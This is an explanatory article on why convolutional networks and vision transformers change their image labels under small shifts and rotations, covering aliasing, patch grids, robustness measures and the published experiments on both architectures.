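# Vision transformers and convolutional networks under small image shifts and rotations

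## What is a small shift or rotation, and how is a classifier's response to it measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "otter". It receives the picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic steps, or layers. Training adjusts the constants in these layers, often many millions of them, until the output agrees with the labels people have given to a large collection of pictures. The usual collection is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for testing.

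When a camera turns very slightly, almost every pixel value changes but the object in the image does not, so ideally the classifier's label should not change either. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested several well-known networks and found that moving the image by one pixel changed the label in up to 30% of cases, depending on the network and on how they moved the image. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that the problem persists in DINOv2, a much newer model of a different type, whose output changed greatly when they moved images sideways by a few pixels. Such figures depend a good deal on how the experimenter changes the image and counts failures.

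### The two architectures

A convolutional network (CNN) processes a picture with filters, which are small grids of weights, say 3 by 3. The network lays a filter over one spot of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, writes the sum of the products into a new grid, and moves the filter to the next spot. This operation is called a convolution. The new grid, called a feature map, has large values wherever the picture contains the pattern that the filter matches. A layer has many filters and so produces many maps. After a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero, the next layer applies its own filters to those maps.

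If the filter moves one pixel at a time, the map is as large as the picture. If it moves two pixels at a time, the map has half the width and half the height. The length of this step is called the stride. Pooling also shrinks a map, by taking a window of, for example, 2 by 2 values and keeping only the largest (max-pooling) or the mean (average pooling), usually with a stride of 2. Strides multiply from layer to layer. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) analyzes VGG, an older CNN, layer by layer. VGG has five blocks that each end in max-pooling with stride 2, so the total stride is 32, and a picture 224 pixels wide leaves the last block as a map 7 positions wide. Many CNNs, including the 50-layer ResNet-50, then average each map over all positions, compute one score per class from the averages, and use the class with the highest score as the label.

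Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took another route. They applied the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to pictures with as few changes as possible. The result is the vision transformer (ViT). It cuts a picture of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches of $P \times P$ pixels along a fixed grid, which gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

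patches. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, that is 14 × 14 = 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns them into a vector, the token for that patch. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, note that this step is algebraically a convolution with filter size $P$ and stride $P$. A ViT, in other words, takes in one step of 16 pixels what a CNN spreads over several strides of 2.

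A transformer has no built-in information about where a token comes from in the image. The ViT therefore adds a positional encoding to each token, which is a learned vector that depends only on the token's place in the grid. These vectors contain no information about the image's layout at the start of training, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring places have similar vectors by the end. The ViT also puts an extra token, called the class token, in front of the others and later predicts the label from it.

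Then comes attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information. From each token $i$ the network computes three vectors with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The new content of token $i$ is a weighted sum of the values of all tokens,

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \underset{j}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A token from the top left corner can thus draw on the bottom right corner in the very first layer, whereas a single convolution only mixes neighbours. After each round of attention, a small two-layer network processes every token on its own. The base model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, has 12 such layers with 12 attention computations side by side in each, and 86 million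 adjustable constants. ViT-B/32 is the same model with 32-pixel patches, and it has to make do with 49 of them.

The relevant difference between CNNs and ViTs is how much each design fixes in advance. Every layer of a CNN processes small neighbourhoods and treats all positions alike. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that in a ViT only the small per-token networks work this way, and the model has to learn nearly everything else about the layout of pictures from examples. In their 2020 results, ViTs trained on ImageNet alone were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, but with 14 to 300 million training pictures they matched or beat the ResNets. Transformers have since become the dominant design in vision. Many of the newer ones include parts of CNNs, such as a few convolutions before the first attention layer, so the two families overlap.

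### Invariance and equivariance

Write $T_\delta x$ for the picture $x$ shifted by $\delta$. A classifier $f$ is shift-invariant if

$$f(T_\delta x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } \delta,$$

so that the output ignores the shift. A layer $F$ is shift-equivariant if

$$F(T_\delta x) = T_\delta F(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } \delta,$$

so that its map moves along with the picture. A classifier needs invariance at the end, and equivariance on the way there is a convenient means to it. If the last feature map merely moves when the picture moves, its average over all positions does not change, and neither does any score that depends only on the average. Azulay and Weiss point out that a CNN with stride 1 throughout and averaging at the end would, by this argument, be invariant to every whole-pixel shift (borders aside), including shifts of pictures unlike anything in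 its training data. Real CNNs use larger strides and ViTs use a patch grid, and exact invariance then fails for most shifts because of aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling too coarsely. How often the label actually changes is something one has to measure.

### Shifting a picture

A shift pushes some pixels out of the frame on one side and leaves a gap on the other. Experimenters fill the gap in three ways.

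In a cyclic shift the pixels that leave on one side come back on the other. For a shift by $a$ rows and $b$ columns,

$$[T_{(a,b)}x]_{h,w} = x_{(h-a) \bmod H,\;(w-b) \bmod W}.$$

A cyclic shift moves pixels pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. It neither loses nor adds pixels, which makes it the cleanest test of the network itself. Chaman and Dokmanic (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, used cyclic shifts for this reason. Together with filters that also wrap around at the edge, these shifts separate the effect of the strides from the effect of the border. However, they leave a seam in the image. Shifting a beach photograph down by ten rows, for example, puts a strip of sand above the sky. No camera produces such a picture, and a network that withstands cyclic shifts perfectly may still fail on ordinary shifts.

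A crop shift imitates a small camera movement. The experimenter usually resizes a picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out a window of 224 by 224. Moving the window sideways by one pixel removes one column of pixels and adds another from the picture, which makes up less than half a percent of the window. Larger shifts can change the content in ways that matter, since they may bring in a second object or cut off part of the first. Shifman and Weiss dealt with this by testing only on pictures whose object lies inside every possible window.

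The last option is to fill the gap with zeros, which appear black, as *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2019) does. The shift then loses a strip of the picture and adds a black bar with a sharp straight edge, to which filters respond strongly. Placing the whole picture on a larger black canvas and moving it there avoids the loss. Azulay and Weiss did this with pictures scaled down to 100 pixels on the shorter side and compared the result with crop shifts. In one widely used version of ResNet-50, a one-pixel crop shift changed the label 6.1% of the time, and a one-pixel move on the black canvas changed it 20% of the time. Two other CNNs showed about the same threefold difference. The black surround may not fully explain it, because the pictures on the canvas were also much smaller than those the networks were trained on. A difference this large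 is still a good reason to check the protocols before comparing percentages across studies.

A shift need not be a whole number of pixels. Michaeli and Soudry also test half-pixel shifts by enlarging the picture through interpolation, which computes values between the known pixels, and then moving the enlarged picture by one pixel.

### Rotating a picture

Rotation cannot do without interpolation. With the centre of the picture at $(0,0)$, a rotation by the angle $\theta$ followed by a shift $(\delta_u, \delta_v)$ sends the pixel at $(u,v)$ to

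$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta_u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta_v.$$

When an image is rotated by 10 degrees, the pixel 100 places to the right of the centre moves to about (98.5, 17.4) relative to the centre, where there is no pixel. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees map the pixel grid onto itself. For other angles, the program has to compute the value at each grid point from the surrounding pixels, most often by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest. This averaging blurs the image. For example, alternating black and white columns become an even grey when sampled exactly halfway between columns. A network may therefore change its label after a rotation more because of the lost fine texture than because of the angle.

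Rotation also causes a problem at the corners. Turning a square image by 5 degrees leaves 4% of the frame empty, and turning it by 30 degrees leaves more than 15% empty. The empty area is usually filled with black, and an equal area of the original image is cut off.

A rotation also moves different parts of a picture by different distances. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the centre stays still, while the middle of each edge moves by about two pixels in a one-degree rotation and almost ten in a five-degree rotation. A network that is perfectly shift-invariant is therefore not guaranteed to give the same output when the picture is rotated.

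### Counting the failures

Let $f(x)$ now be the predicted label, $y$ the correct one, and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of transformations $t$ that the test allows. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. Three measures carry most of the literature:

$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x)) = f(x)\big]$$

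$$\text{worst-case stability} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\min_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x)) = f(x)\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\min_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\mathbf{1}\big[f(t(x)) = y\big]$$

Consistency is the probability that a random transformation leaves the predicted label unchanged. Worst-case stability counts an image as a failure if even one transformation changes that label. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every transformation.

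Suppose there are 100 images and nine allowed shifts. Ninety images keep their label under every shift, and each of the other ten changes its label under exactly one. Of the 900 shifted images, 890 keep their label, so consistency is about 98.9%, while worst-case stability is 90%. If the ten images had changed their label under all nine shifts, both measures would be 90%. A wide gap between the measures therefore means that many images change their label under only a few of the shifts.

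Now suppose the network labels 80 of the 100 unshifted images correctly, including eight of the ten unstable ones. Worst-case accuracy is then 72%, counting the unshifted image as one of the allowed cases. Worst-case accuracy can never exceed worst-case stability, because an image labeled correctly every time also gets the same label every time. Stability figures are of little use without accuracy figures, because a stable label can still be wrong. A program that labels every image "otter" has perfect consistency and perfect worst-case stability, but it is right on only one in a thousand ImageNet images.

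Worst-case figures also depend on how many transformations the test includes. Adding more can only lower the figures or leave them unchanged, so a figure from a search over nine shifts is not comparable with one from a search over several hundred. Consistency figures depend on which images are compared. Zhang compares two random shifts of an image with each other, while others compare a shifted image with the original. In the example above, Zhang's version gives about 98.0% instead of 98.9% for the same network and the same failures.

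Papers also use the term "adversarial robustness" for different things. Shifman and Weiss use it for worst-case stability, while Michaeli and Soudry use it as the heading of a section that reports worst-case accuracy. In most of machine learning, it means resistance to tiny, carefully chosen changes in pixel values, with no movement of the image. This resistance does not reliably carry over to shifts and rotations. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained against pixel changes scored 1.2% in the worst case over shifts and rotations, compared with 26% for an ordinary network.

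All three measures use only the label, which can stay the same even when the network's confidence in it drops sharply. Azulay and Weiss therefore also recorded how much the probability of the top class changed. Shifman and Weiss used the vector from which the network computes its scores to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, then checked whether the shifted image led to the same one. This test is much stricter, so its percentages should be listed separately from those for labels.

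### The search of 775 combinations

The worst-case test for shifts and rotations together goes back to Engstrom and colleagues, who posted their paper in December 2017 and published it in 2019. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with showing in 2015 that small movements can fool networks on small pictures, and they added a systematic search. For ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 with pictures 299 pixels wide and allowed rotations within ±30 degrees and shifts within ±24 pixels. They tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, all equally spaced, for a total of 775 per image. They filled the exposed areas with black and used bilinear interpolation.

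On untouched images the network was right 75.96% of the time. The accuracies after transformation were as follows.

| Allowed transformations | One random transformation | Worst case on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 73.24% | 60.42% |
| Rotations only | 67.90% | 44.98% |
| Both together | 63.39% | 31.42% |

A random movement lowered the network's accuracy by about 13 points, and the worst movement lowered it by about 45. The random column shows accuracy rather than consistency, but the drop in accuracy sets an upper limit on consistency. If accuracy falls by 12.6 points, the predicted label must have changed for at least 12.6% of images, so consistency was at most about 87%. By the same reasoning, worst-case stability was at most about 55%.

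Rotation looks far more harmful than shift in this table, but a different choice of ranges could narrow the gap. A 30-degree rotation moves the middle of an image edge by 77 pixels, more than twice as far as the largest shift tested, and it also blurs the image and leaves black corners.

The transformations can push part of the object out of the frame, but that cannot be the main cause of the network's failure. When Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested on pictures with a wide black margin, so that nothing was lost, worst-case accuracy was even lower than without the margin. It was 15.38%, compared with 73.60% on untouched images.

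They also compared ways of finding the shifts and rotations that fool the network. Ten random tries per image lowered accuracy to 47.83%. A search that followed the gradient, the standard method for attacks on pixel values, took 200 steps and lowered it only to 63.12%, hardly more than a single random try did. The angles that fool the network are scattered among harmless ones, so a gradient search gets stuck. Trying every combination on a grid is crude but practical, because only three numbers vary. Neighbouring shifts on this grid are 12 pixels apart, so the search can miss worse cases, and the true worst-case accuracy within the allowed range is at most 31.42%.

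Training the network on whichever of ten random transformations of each picture it handled worst raised worst-case accuracy to 52.76%, with no loss on untouched images. Adding a majority vote over several random transformations at test time raised it to 56%. Training on random shifts and rotations without selecting the worst did not help, leaving worst-case accuracy at 32.90% and lowering accuracy on untouched images by ten points.

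All of these networks were convolutional, since the vision transformer did not yet exist. Researchers later ran the same kind of grid search on transformers, and in 2025 Michaeli and Soudry still reported worst-case accuracy over a grid of shifts.

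## Why can a one-pixel shift change the output of either architecture?

Both architectures discard positions as they process an image. A CNN does this in every layer that moves its filter or pooling window by more than one position at a time, and a ViT does it once, when it cuts the image into patches. The values they keep depend on how the image lines up with the sampling points, and a one-pixel shift changes that alignment.

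### Strides and aliasing

Zhang uses the signal 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 as an example. Max-pooling it in pairs, (0,0), (1,1), (0,0) and (1,1), gives 0,1,0,1. Shifting the signal cyclically by one place gives 0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0. Every pair now holds a 0 and a 1, so max-pooling gives 1,1,1,1. The pattern in the signal is the same, but the average over positions, from which a network like ResNet-50 computes its class scores, has risen from 0.5 to 1.

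The pooling layer can be split into two steps. The first takes the maximum of every two neighbours, moving one place at a time and wrapping around at the end. This gives 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1, and if the signal moves by one place, so does this list. The second step keeps every second value. Starting from the first value leaves 0,1,0,1, and starting from the second leaves 1,1,1,1. In this example, the output changes because half of the values are discarded, not because the layer takes the maximum.

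The full list has a mean of 0.75 and a component that alternates from place to place (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25 and so on). Every second value has the same sign of this component, so in a sample of only those values it can't be distinguished from a constant. The mean of the sample is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 or 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, depending on where the sampling starts. These are the two averages found above. This effect is called aliasing. A component too fine for the sampling step appears in the samples as a coarser one, in a form that depends on the starting place. By the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, samples taken every $s$ places determine a signal only if all its oscillations have periods longer than $2s$ places.

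Azulay and Weiss turned the theorem into a condition on classifiers in 2018. Let $r(x)$ be the full map of a layer before the stride, and let $x_i$ be the positions that the stride keeps. They call the map "shiftable" if a fixed interpolation rule $B$ recovers every value from the kept ones:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i).$$

Summing over all positions gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i),$$

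where $K$ does not depend on $i$. The left side stays the same when the picture moves, borders aside, so the sum over the kept positions does too. A CNN that averages a shiftable map at the end is thus shift-invariant even though it has discarded positions. Their illustration is a filter that responds to some part of an object, say an eye, only when the part sits exactly in the middle of the filter. With a stride of 2, this filter responds to an eye on an even pixel and gives nothing for an eye on an odd one. A filter whose response falls off gradually around the middle does not have this problem.

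Blurring a map before the stride makes it smoother, but later layers can undo the benefit. Azulay and Weiss show this with a single 1 among zeros, which they blur with the weights 1,4,6,4,1 and then sample at every second place. Depending on the position of the 1, the samples are 0,4,4,0 or 1,6,1,0. Both add up to 8, consistent with the theorem. If the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the first set adds up to 0 and the second to 6. Nonlinear steps of this kind follow almost every convolution, so a smooth input does not ensure that a network's deeper maps are smooth.

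### How often trained networks fail, and on which pictures

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained CNNs on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Besides the crop shift and the move on a black canvas, they tried moving the picture on a canvas filled in from neighbouring pixels and enlarging it by one pixel. Failure rates differed widely between networks with the same layers. The ResNet-50 rates given earlier, 6.1% for crop shifts and 20% on the black canvas, are for a version from the software library PyTorch. For a version from the library Keras, they were 14% and 29%. For VGG16, the Keras version was more stable, with a failure rate of 11% on the black canvas against 18% for the PyTorch version. Strides explain why failures are possible, but the number of failures evidently also depends on the weights that training happens to produce.

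The failures also became more common with depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained small classifiers on the output of intermediate layers and repeated the crop shift, the label changed less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for layers that came after more strides and nonlinear steps. One of their networks, InceptionResNetV2, reduces the resolution by a factor of 60, by their count, so exact invariance holds for only one in $60^2 = 3{,}600$ shifts. They also trained a small CNN without strides on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy was roughly 80%, about the same as that of the same kind of network with strides, and shifts did not change its output. This is the most direct evidence that subsampling is the cause. For pictures of ordinary size, a network without strides requires too much computation, since every map stays as large as the picture.

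The usual training procedure takes a random crop of each picture, so the network sees the same object at many offsets. Azulay and Weiss argue that a network can fit all of these crops by becoming invariant to shifts only in pictures like those in the training set. Those pictures are far from random, because photographers centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the pictures were close-ups with the face in the middle.

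To test the argument, they measured how similar each test picture was to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel crop shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical ones in nearly 30% of cases. This pattern was almost the same across three different networks. The size of the object on the canvas had a similar effect. The label changed roughly 10% of the time for pictures embedded at about 220 pixels, and roughly 30% of the time in the more modern networks for those embedded at about 100 pixels.

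Confidence may account for part of the result, because a classifier is also more confident about typical pictures, and a confident label needs a larger change before it flips. Azulay and Weiss found that the confidence of one CNN does predict the sensitivity of others, though apparently less well than typicality does. However, the changes in probability, which do not depend on a label flipping, show the same trend as the changes in label.

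### The patch grid

A ViT's patch embedding is a strided convolution, so everything said about strides applies to it. Suppose a patch is four places long and the network computes one number per patch, called a token, using the weights 1,2,3,4. The signal 0,0,1,1,2,0,0,0 has two patches. The token for 0,0,1,1 is $3 + 4 = 7$, and the token for 2,0,0,0 is 2. Shifting the signal cyclically to the left gives the following tokens.

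| Shift to the left | Signal | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0,0,1,1,2,0,0,0 | 7 and 2 |
| 1 | 0,1,1,2,0,0,0,0 | 13 and 0 |
| 2 | 1,1,2,0,0,0,0,0 | 9 and 0 |
| 3 | 1,2,0,0,0,0,0,1 | 5 and 4 |
| 4 | 2,0,0,0,0,0,1,1 | 2 and 7 |

A shift by one place replaces the tokens 7 and 2 with 13 and 0, so reordering the new tokens cannot recover the original ones. A shift by four places gives the original tokens in swapped order. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, prove more generally that with patches of length $L$, any cyclic shift of a signal produces one of $L$ different token sequences, up to reordering. A picture has two dimensions, so patches of 16 by 16 pixels give $16^2 = 256$ different sets of tokens for the same picture.

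A sideways shift by one pixel replaces only 16 of the 256 pixels in a patch. The other 240 pixels stay in the patch, but each moves to a different weight. If $w_k$ are the weights along one row of the patch and $x_k$ the pixel values, a shift by one pixel to the left changes that row's contribution to the token by

$$\sum_k w_k\,(x_{k+1} - x_k).$$

In the example, this is $2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 1 = 6$, the difference between 13 and 7. The change depends on the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is small for a patch of blue sky and can be large for fur, grass or printed text.

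*ResVision* (2026) measures how much of this change survives the later layers. It shifts a grating, a regular pattern of stripes, by half a period so that the light and dark stripes change places. It then computes the cosine distance between the vectors before and after the shift, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. With two stripe periods per 32 pixels, the distance was 1.42 right after the patch projection and 0.069 at the end of the encoder. With four periods, it was 1.63 and 0.047. By this measure, the encoder removed most of the change. These distances can't be used to estimate how often labels change, though, because a grating is an unusual image and vectors late in a network often share a large common part that makes all their cosine distances small.

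Later layers can do this because a token in ViT-B/16 has as many numbers as its patch, so the patch embedding can in principle keep everything in the patch. Max-pooling, by contrast, can turn the signal 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 into 1,1,1,1, and later layers cannot recover the zeros. After a shift, the patch embedding can still preserve the picture, but in a different code, and the network has to learn from examples that 256 codes stand for the same picture.

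### The transformer module by module

In 2023, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues and, independently, Ding, Soselia and colleagues in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* identified the parts of the transformer that break shift-equivariance. In 2025, Michaeli and Soudry made a similar list, but included several parts that Ding and colleagues had found to be shift-equivariant, such as layer normalisation. The two lists are compatible because they concern different kinds of shift. For the modules after the patch embedding, Ding and colleagues consider shifts by whole token positions, which reorder the tokens without changing them. Michaeli and Soudry treat the image and every later feature map as samples of a continuous signal, and consider shifts of that signal by any distance, including a fraction of the spacing between samples.

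| Module | Shift by whole tokens | Shift by part of a token |
|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | preserves equivariance | breaks it |
| Absolute positional encoding | breaks it | breaks it |
| Relative positional encoding | preserves it, except across the seam of a cyclic shift | no guarantee |
| Global attention with softmax | preserves it | breaks it |
| Window attention | only for multiples of the window | breaks it |
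| Patch merging | only for multiples of the merging factor | breaks it |
| Normalisation of each token | preserves it | breaks it |
| Linear layers on each token | preserve it | preserve it |
| Pointwise nonlinearities | preserve it | break it |

**Absolute positional encoding.** The original ViT adds a vector $p_i$ to the token $t_i$ at position $i$. If the image shifts by exactly one patch, the tokens keep their values but move to the next position, so position $i$ holds $t_{i-1} + p_i$ instead of $t_i + p_i$. This kind of ViT is therefore not exactly equivariant to any shift, even one that lines up with the patch grid.

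*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) shows that trained classifiers use position information. The experiment isolates the features inside the network that carry position and swaps them between patches. Swapping them between the same patch of different pictures lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Swapping them between different patches of one picture lowered it by 25 to 32 points and, in one example, changed the prediction from coffee pot to water jug. Swaps within a picture are much more disruptive than a shift, because they scramble the layout, whereas a shift moves every token the same way. Neighbouring places have similar vectors in a trained ViT, so a shift by one patch should change the sums $t_i + p_i$ only a little.

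A segmentation test in *What DINO saw* (2026) fits this milder expectation. Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, and the usual score is the average overlap between predicted and correct areas. For DINOv2, a cyclic shift lowered the overlap only from 0.762 to 0.760, while rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered it to 0.456. The experimenters undid the shift on the features before computing the labels. A grid of tokens allows this to be done exactly only when the shift is a whole number of patches, so the result probably reflects the positional encoding more than the changing content of the patches.

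Many later models use relative positional encoding, which adds a number to the attention score of tokens $i$ and $j$ that depends only on the offset $i - j$. Two tokens that move together keep their offset, so Michaeli and Soudry count these schemes as equivariant at the level of tokens. Ding and colleagues count them as breaking equivariance. The difference comes from cyclic shifts, which can change the offset. In a row of 14 tokens, the last two are one place apart, but a cyclic shift by one place sends the last token to the front, 13 places from the other. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues make the same point and count offsets around the circle instead. A crop shift avoids this problem because a token that leaves the frame does not come back on the other side, though its disappearance changes the attention sums of the other tokens.

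**Attention, normalisation and nonlinearities.** An attention weight depends only on the content of the two tokens involved, so if the tokens change order, the outputs change order with them. To see what happens with fractional shifts, collect the tokens as rows of a matrix and write a cyclic shift as multiplication by a matrix $S$. The queries, keys and values become $SQ$, $SK$ and $SV$, and the matrix of scores $Z = QK^\top/\sqrt{D_h}$ becomes $SZS^\top$. For a shift by whole tokens, $S$ merely reorders rows, and

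$$\mathrm{softmax}(SZS^\top)\,SV = S\,\mathrm{softmax}(Z)\,S^\top S V = S\,\mathrm{softmax}(Z)\,V,$$

because $S^\top S$ is the identity. For a shift by part of a token, every row of $S$ mixes several tokens. The exponential of a mixture is not the mixture of the exponentials, so the first equality fails. Without the softmax, the identity $S^\top S = I$ is all one needs, and the output moves correctly for fractions of a token as well. Michaeli and Soudry prove this through the Fourier transform and base their own network on attention without a softmax over tokens.

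Layer normalisation works on one token at a time, subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their spread. If a token moves to another position, its normalised version moves with it. This does not carry over to points halfway between tokens, because normalising the average of two tokens can give a different result from averaging their normalised versions. For example, the tokens (1, −1) and (−3, 3) normalise to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 0), but the average of the original tokens is (−1, 1), which normalises to itself. Michaeli and Soudry avoid this by dividing all the tokens in a layer by a common spread. Pointwise nonlinearities fail because they create detail too fine for the spacing of the samples, as the blurred signal above illustrates.

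The class token is another apparent disagreement. Michaeli and Soudry list it as a problem because this extra token at the front of the sequence is not part of the signal that the other tokens sample. It is harmless for whole-token shifts, because it attends to all the patches and a sum over them does not depend on their order. Without positional encoding, its output would therefore be invariant to these shifts.

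In a ViT-B/16, a one-pixel shift is a sixteenth of a token, so it falls in the right-hand column of the table. The two columns are useful for different repairs. If a network chooses its patch grid based on the image so that the same tokens always come out, as Ding and colleagues propose, whole-pixel shifts become whole-token shifts and the softmax and normalisation can stay. A repair that smooths the signal instead has to address every module in the right-hand column.

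**Window attention and patch merging.** Attention between all pairs of tokens takes a lot of computation, so several later designs restrict it. Swin, a widely used transformer from 2021, starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels and computes attention only within windows of 7 by 7 tokens. Between stages, it merges each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring tokens into one. The windows sit on a fixed grid, so if the tokens move by one place, each window loses one column of tokens and gains another. The tokens are then grouped differently even if their values haven't changed. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues show that patch merging is also a strided convolution, with a stride equal to the merging factor. Ding and colleagues found the same weakness in Twins, which computes some of its attention against a reduced set of tokens. These designs reduce resolution gradually, as CNNs do, and add more steps where alignment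 matters.

### How far a picture must move before the grid repeats

If $\delta$ is a multiple of $s_1$, a layer with stride $s_1$ turns a cyclic shift of $\delta$ pixels in its input into a shift of $\delta/s_1$ places in its output map. For the next layer, with stride $s_2$, $\delta/s_1$ must be a multiple of $s_2$. Across all layers, the sampling grid stays aligned when $\delta$ is a multiple of the total stride, which is the product of all the strides. A 224 by 224 pixel image has $224^2 = 50{,}176$ cyclic shifts, including the zero shift, and the last column of the following table counts those that keep the grid aligned. ConvNeXt is a CNN from 2022 that borrows several design choices from transformers.

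| Design | Steps | Grid repeats after | Aligned shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT/16 | 16 | 16 pixels | 196 |
| ViT/32 | 32 | 32 pixels | 49 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 32 pixels | 49 |
| ConvNeXt | 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 32 pixels | 49 |
| Swin-T | patches and merging: 4 × 2 × 2 × 2; windows of 7 tokens in each stage | windows: 28, 56, 112 and 224 pixels | 1 |

Swin-T, the smallest standard Swin, has tokens 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart in its four stages. Each window is seven tokens wide, which gives the window lengths in the table. A shift of 112 pixels lines up the windows of the first three stages but not the last merging step, because 112 is not a multiple of 32. Only a shift of the full 224 pixels meets all the conditions, and that returns the original picture.

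By this count, ResNet-50 should be more fragile than ViT/16 because its grid is coarser, so the patch grid alone does not show that transformers must be worse. However, the count weights all misalignments equally and leaves out other parts of a network that depend on position. Absolute positional encoding prevents ViT/16 from being exactly invariant to 16-pixel shifts, and the zeros that a CNN normally adds around the border of each feature map do the same to ResNet-50 for 32-pixel shifts.

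VGG-16 depends on position in another way, because it gives each position in its last map its own weights instead of averaging the map. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, replaced this step with averaging and tested the result on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels. The average loss of accuracy relative to the centred picture fell from 0.09 to 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the variant. They attribute the fragility of standard CNNs to the position-dependent layers, but this can only be part of the explanation, since ResNet-50 averages its last map and still failed in Azulay and Weiss's tests.

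### Overlapping filters and small steps

Two CNNs with the same total stride can respond very differently to a shift, depending on how smooth their feature maps are when downsampled. In ResNet-50, the first filter is 7 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time, so neighbouring outputs share five of their seven columns. Their values tend to be similar, and a one-pixel shift produces values in between. Patches in a ViT don't overlap, so a small shift can move a detail near the edge of a patch entirely from one token to the next.

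According to the sampling theorem, samples taken with a stride of $P$ pixels can represent only oscillations with periods longer than $2P$ pixels, so the filter has to suppress the rest. Averaging over $P$ pixels completely removes oscillations with a period of exactly $P$, but lets through much of those with periods between $P$ and $2P$. A filter that suppresses these properly must be wider than its stride, but a patch embedding's filter is by definition no wider than its stride.

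Overlap alone would not make a ViT/16 stable under small shifts. Michaeli and Soudry point out that a single smoothing filter strong enough for a step of 16 pixels would destroy most of the fine detail in the picture, including much of what a classifier needs. They instead use several convolutions with small strides. The network then has to suppress only the finest detail in the current map before each stride, and it can first convert that detail into a coarser form. For instance, a filter for vertical stripes, followed by a nonlinear step and some smoothing, produces a map of where the stripes are. That map varies slowly even if the stripes are only two pixels wide, so subsampling preserves it.

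Ordinary CNNs subsample in small steps, but nothing guarantees that their feature maps are smooth. Training rewards only correct labels, so the network will learn sharp maps if they help it classify. Some of ResNet-50's shortcut connections keep every second position without mixing in its neighbours. Like a ViT, ConvNeXt starts by splitting the image into non-overlapping patches, in its case 4 by 4 pixels, and it uses wide overlapping filters only between its reductions of resolution. In theory, CNNs therefore have an advantage in how gently they can subsample, and ViT/16 has a small one in the length of its grid. The theory does not determine which advantage is larger in a trained network.

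### Does the sensitivity follow the grid?

If misalignment with the grid causes the failures, the failure rate should depend on the shift modulo the patch size. For a ViT/16 and cyclic shifts, it should be low at 0, 16 and 32 pixels and higher in between. A shift by 15 pixels should be about as harmful as a shift by 1, because it is one pixel short of a whole patch. A CNN with five stride-2 layers should show a finer pattern, because an odd shift misaligns all five layers, a shift by 2 pixels only four, a shift by 16 only the last, and a shift by 32 none. With crop shifts, the failure rate should show the same periodic pattern on top of a gradual rise, since larger shifts change more of what is in the frame.

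Experiments have confirmed the pattern in CNNs. Azulay and Weiss cite Zhang's finding that the output of modern CNNs is stable when the shift is a multiple of the subsampling factor. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues built a small network with one pooling layer and averaging at the end, and trained it to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. With pooling windows of 2, 3 and 4 pixels, accuracy peaked at shifts that were multiples of the window size and dropped in between. Their modified VGG-16 still showed regular bands of higher loss on digits at 128 and 256 pixels, though at 128 pixels the loss reached only about 0.04.

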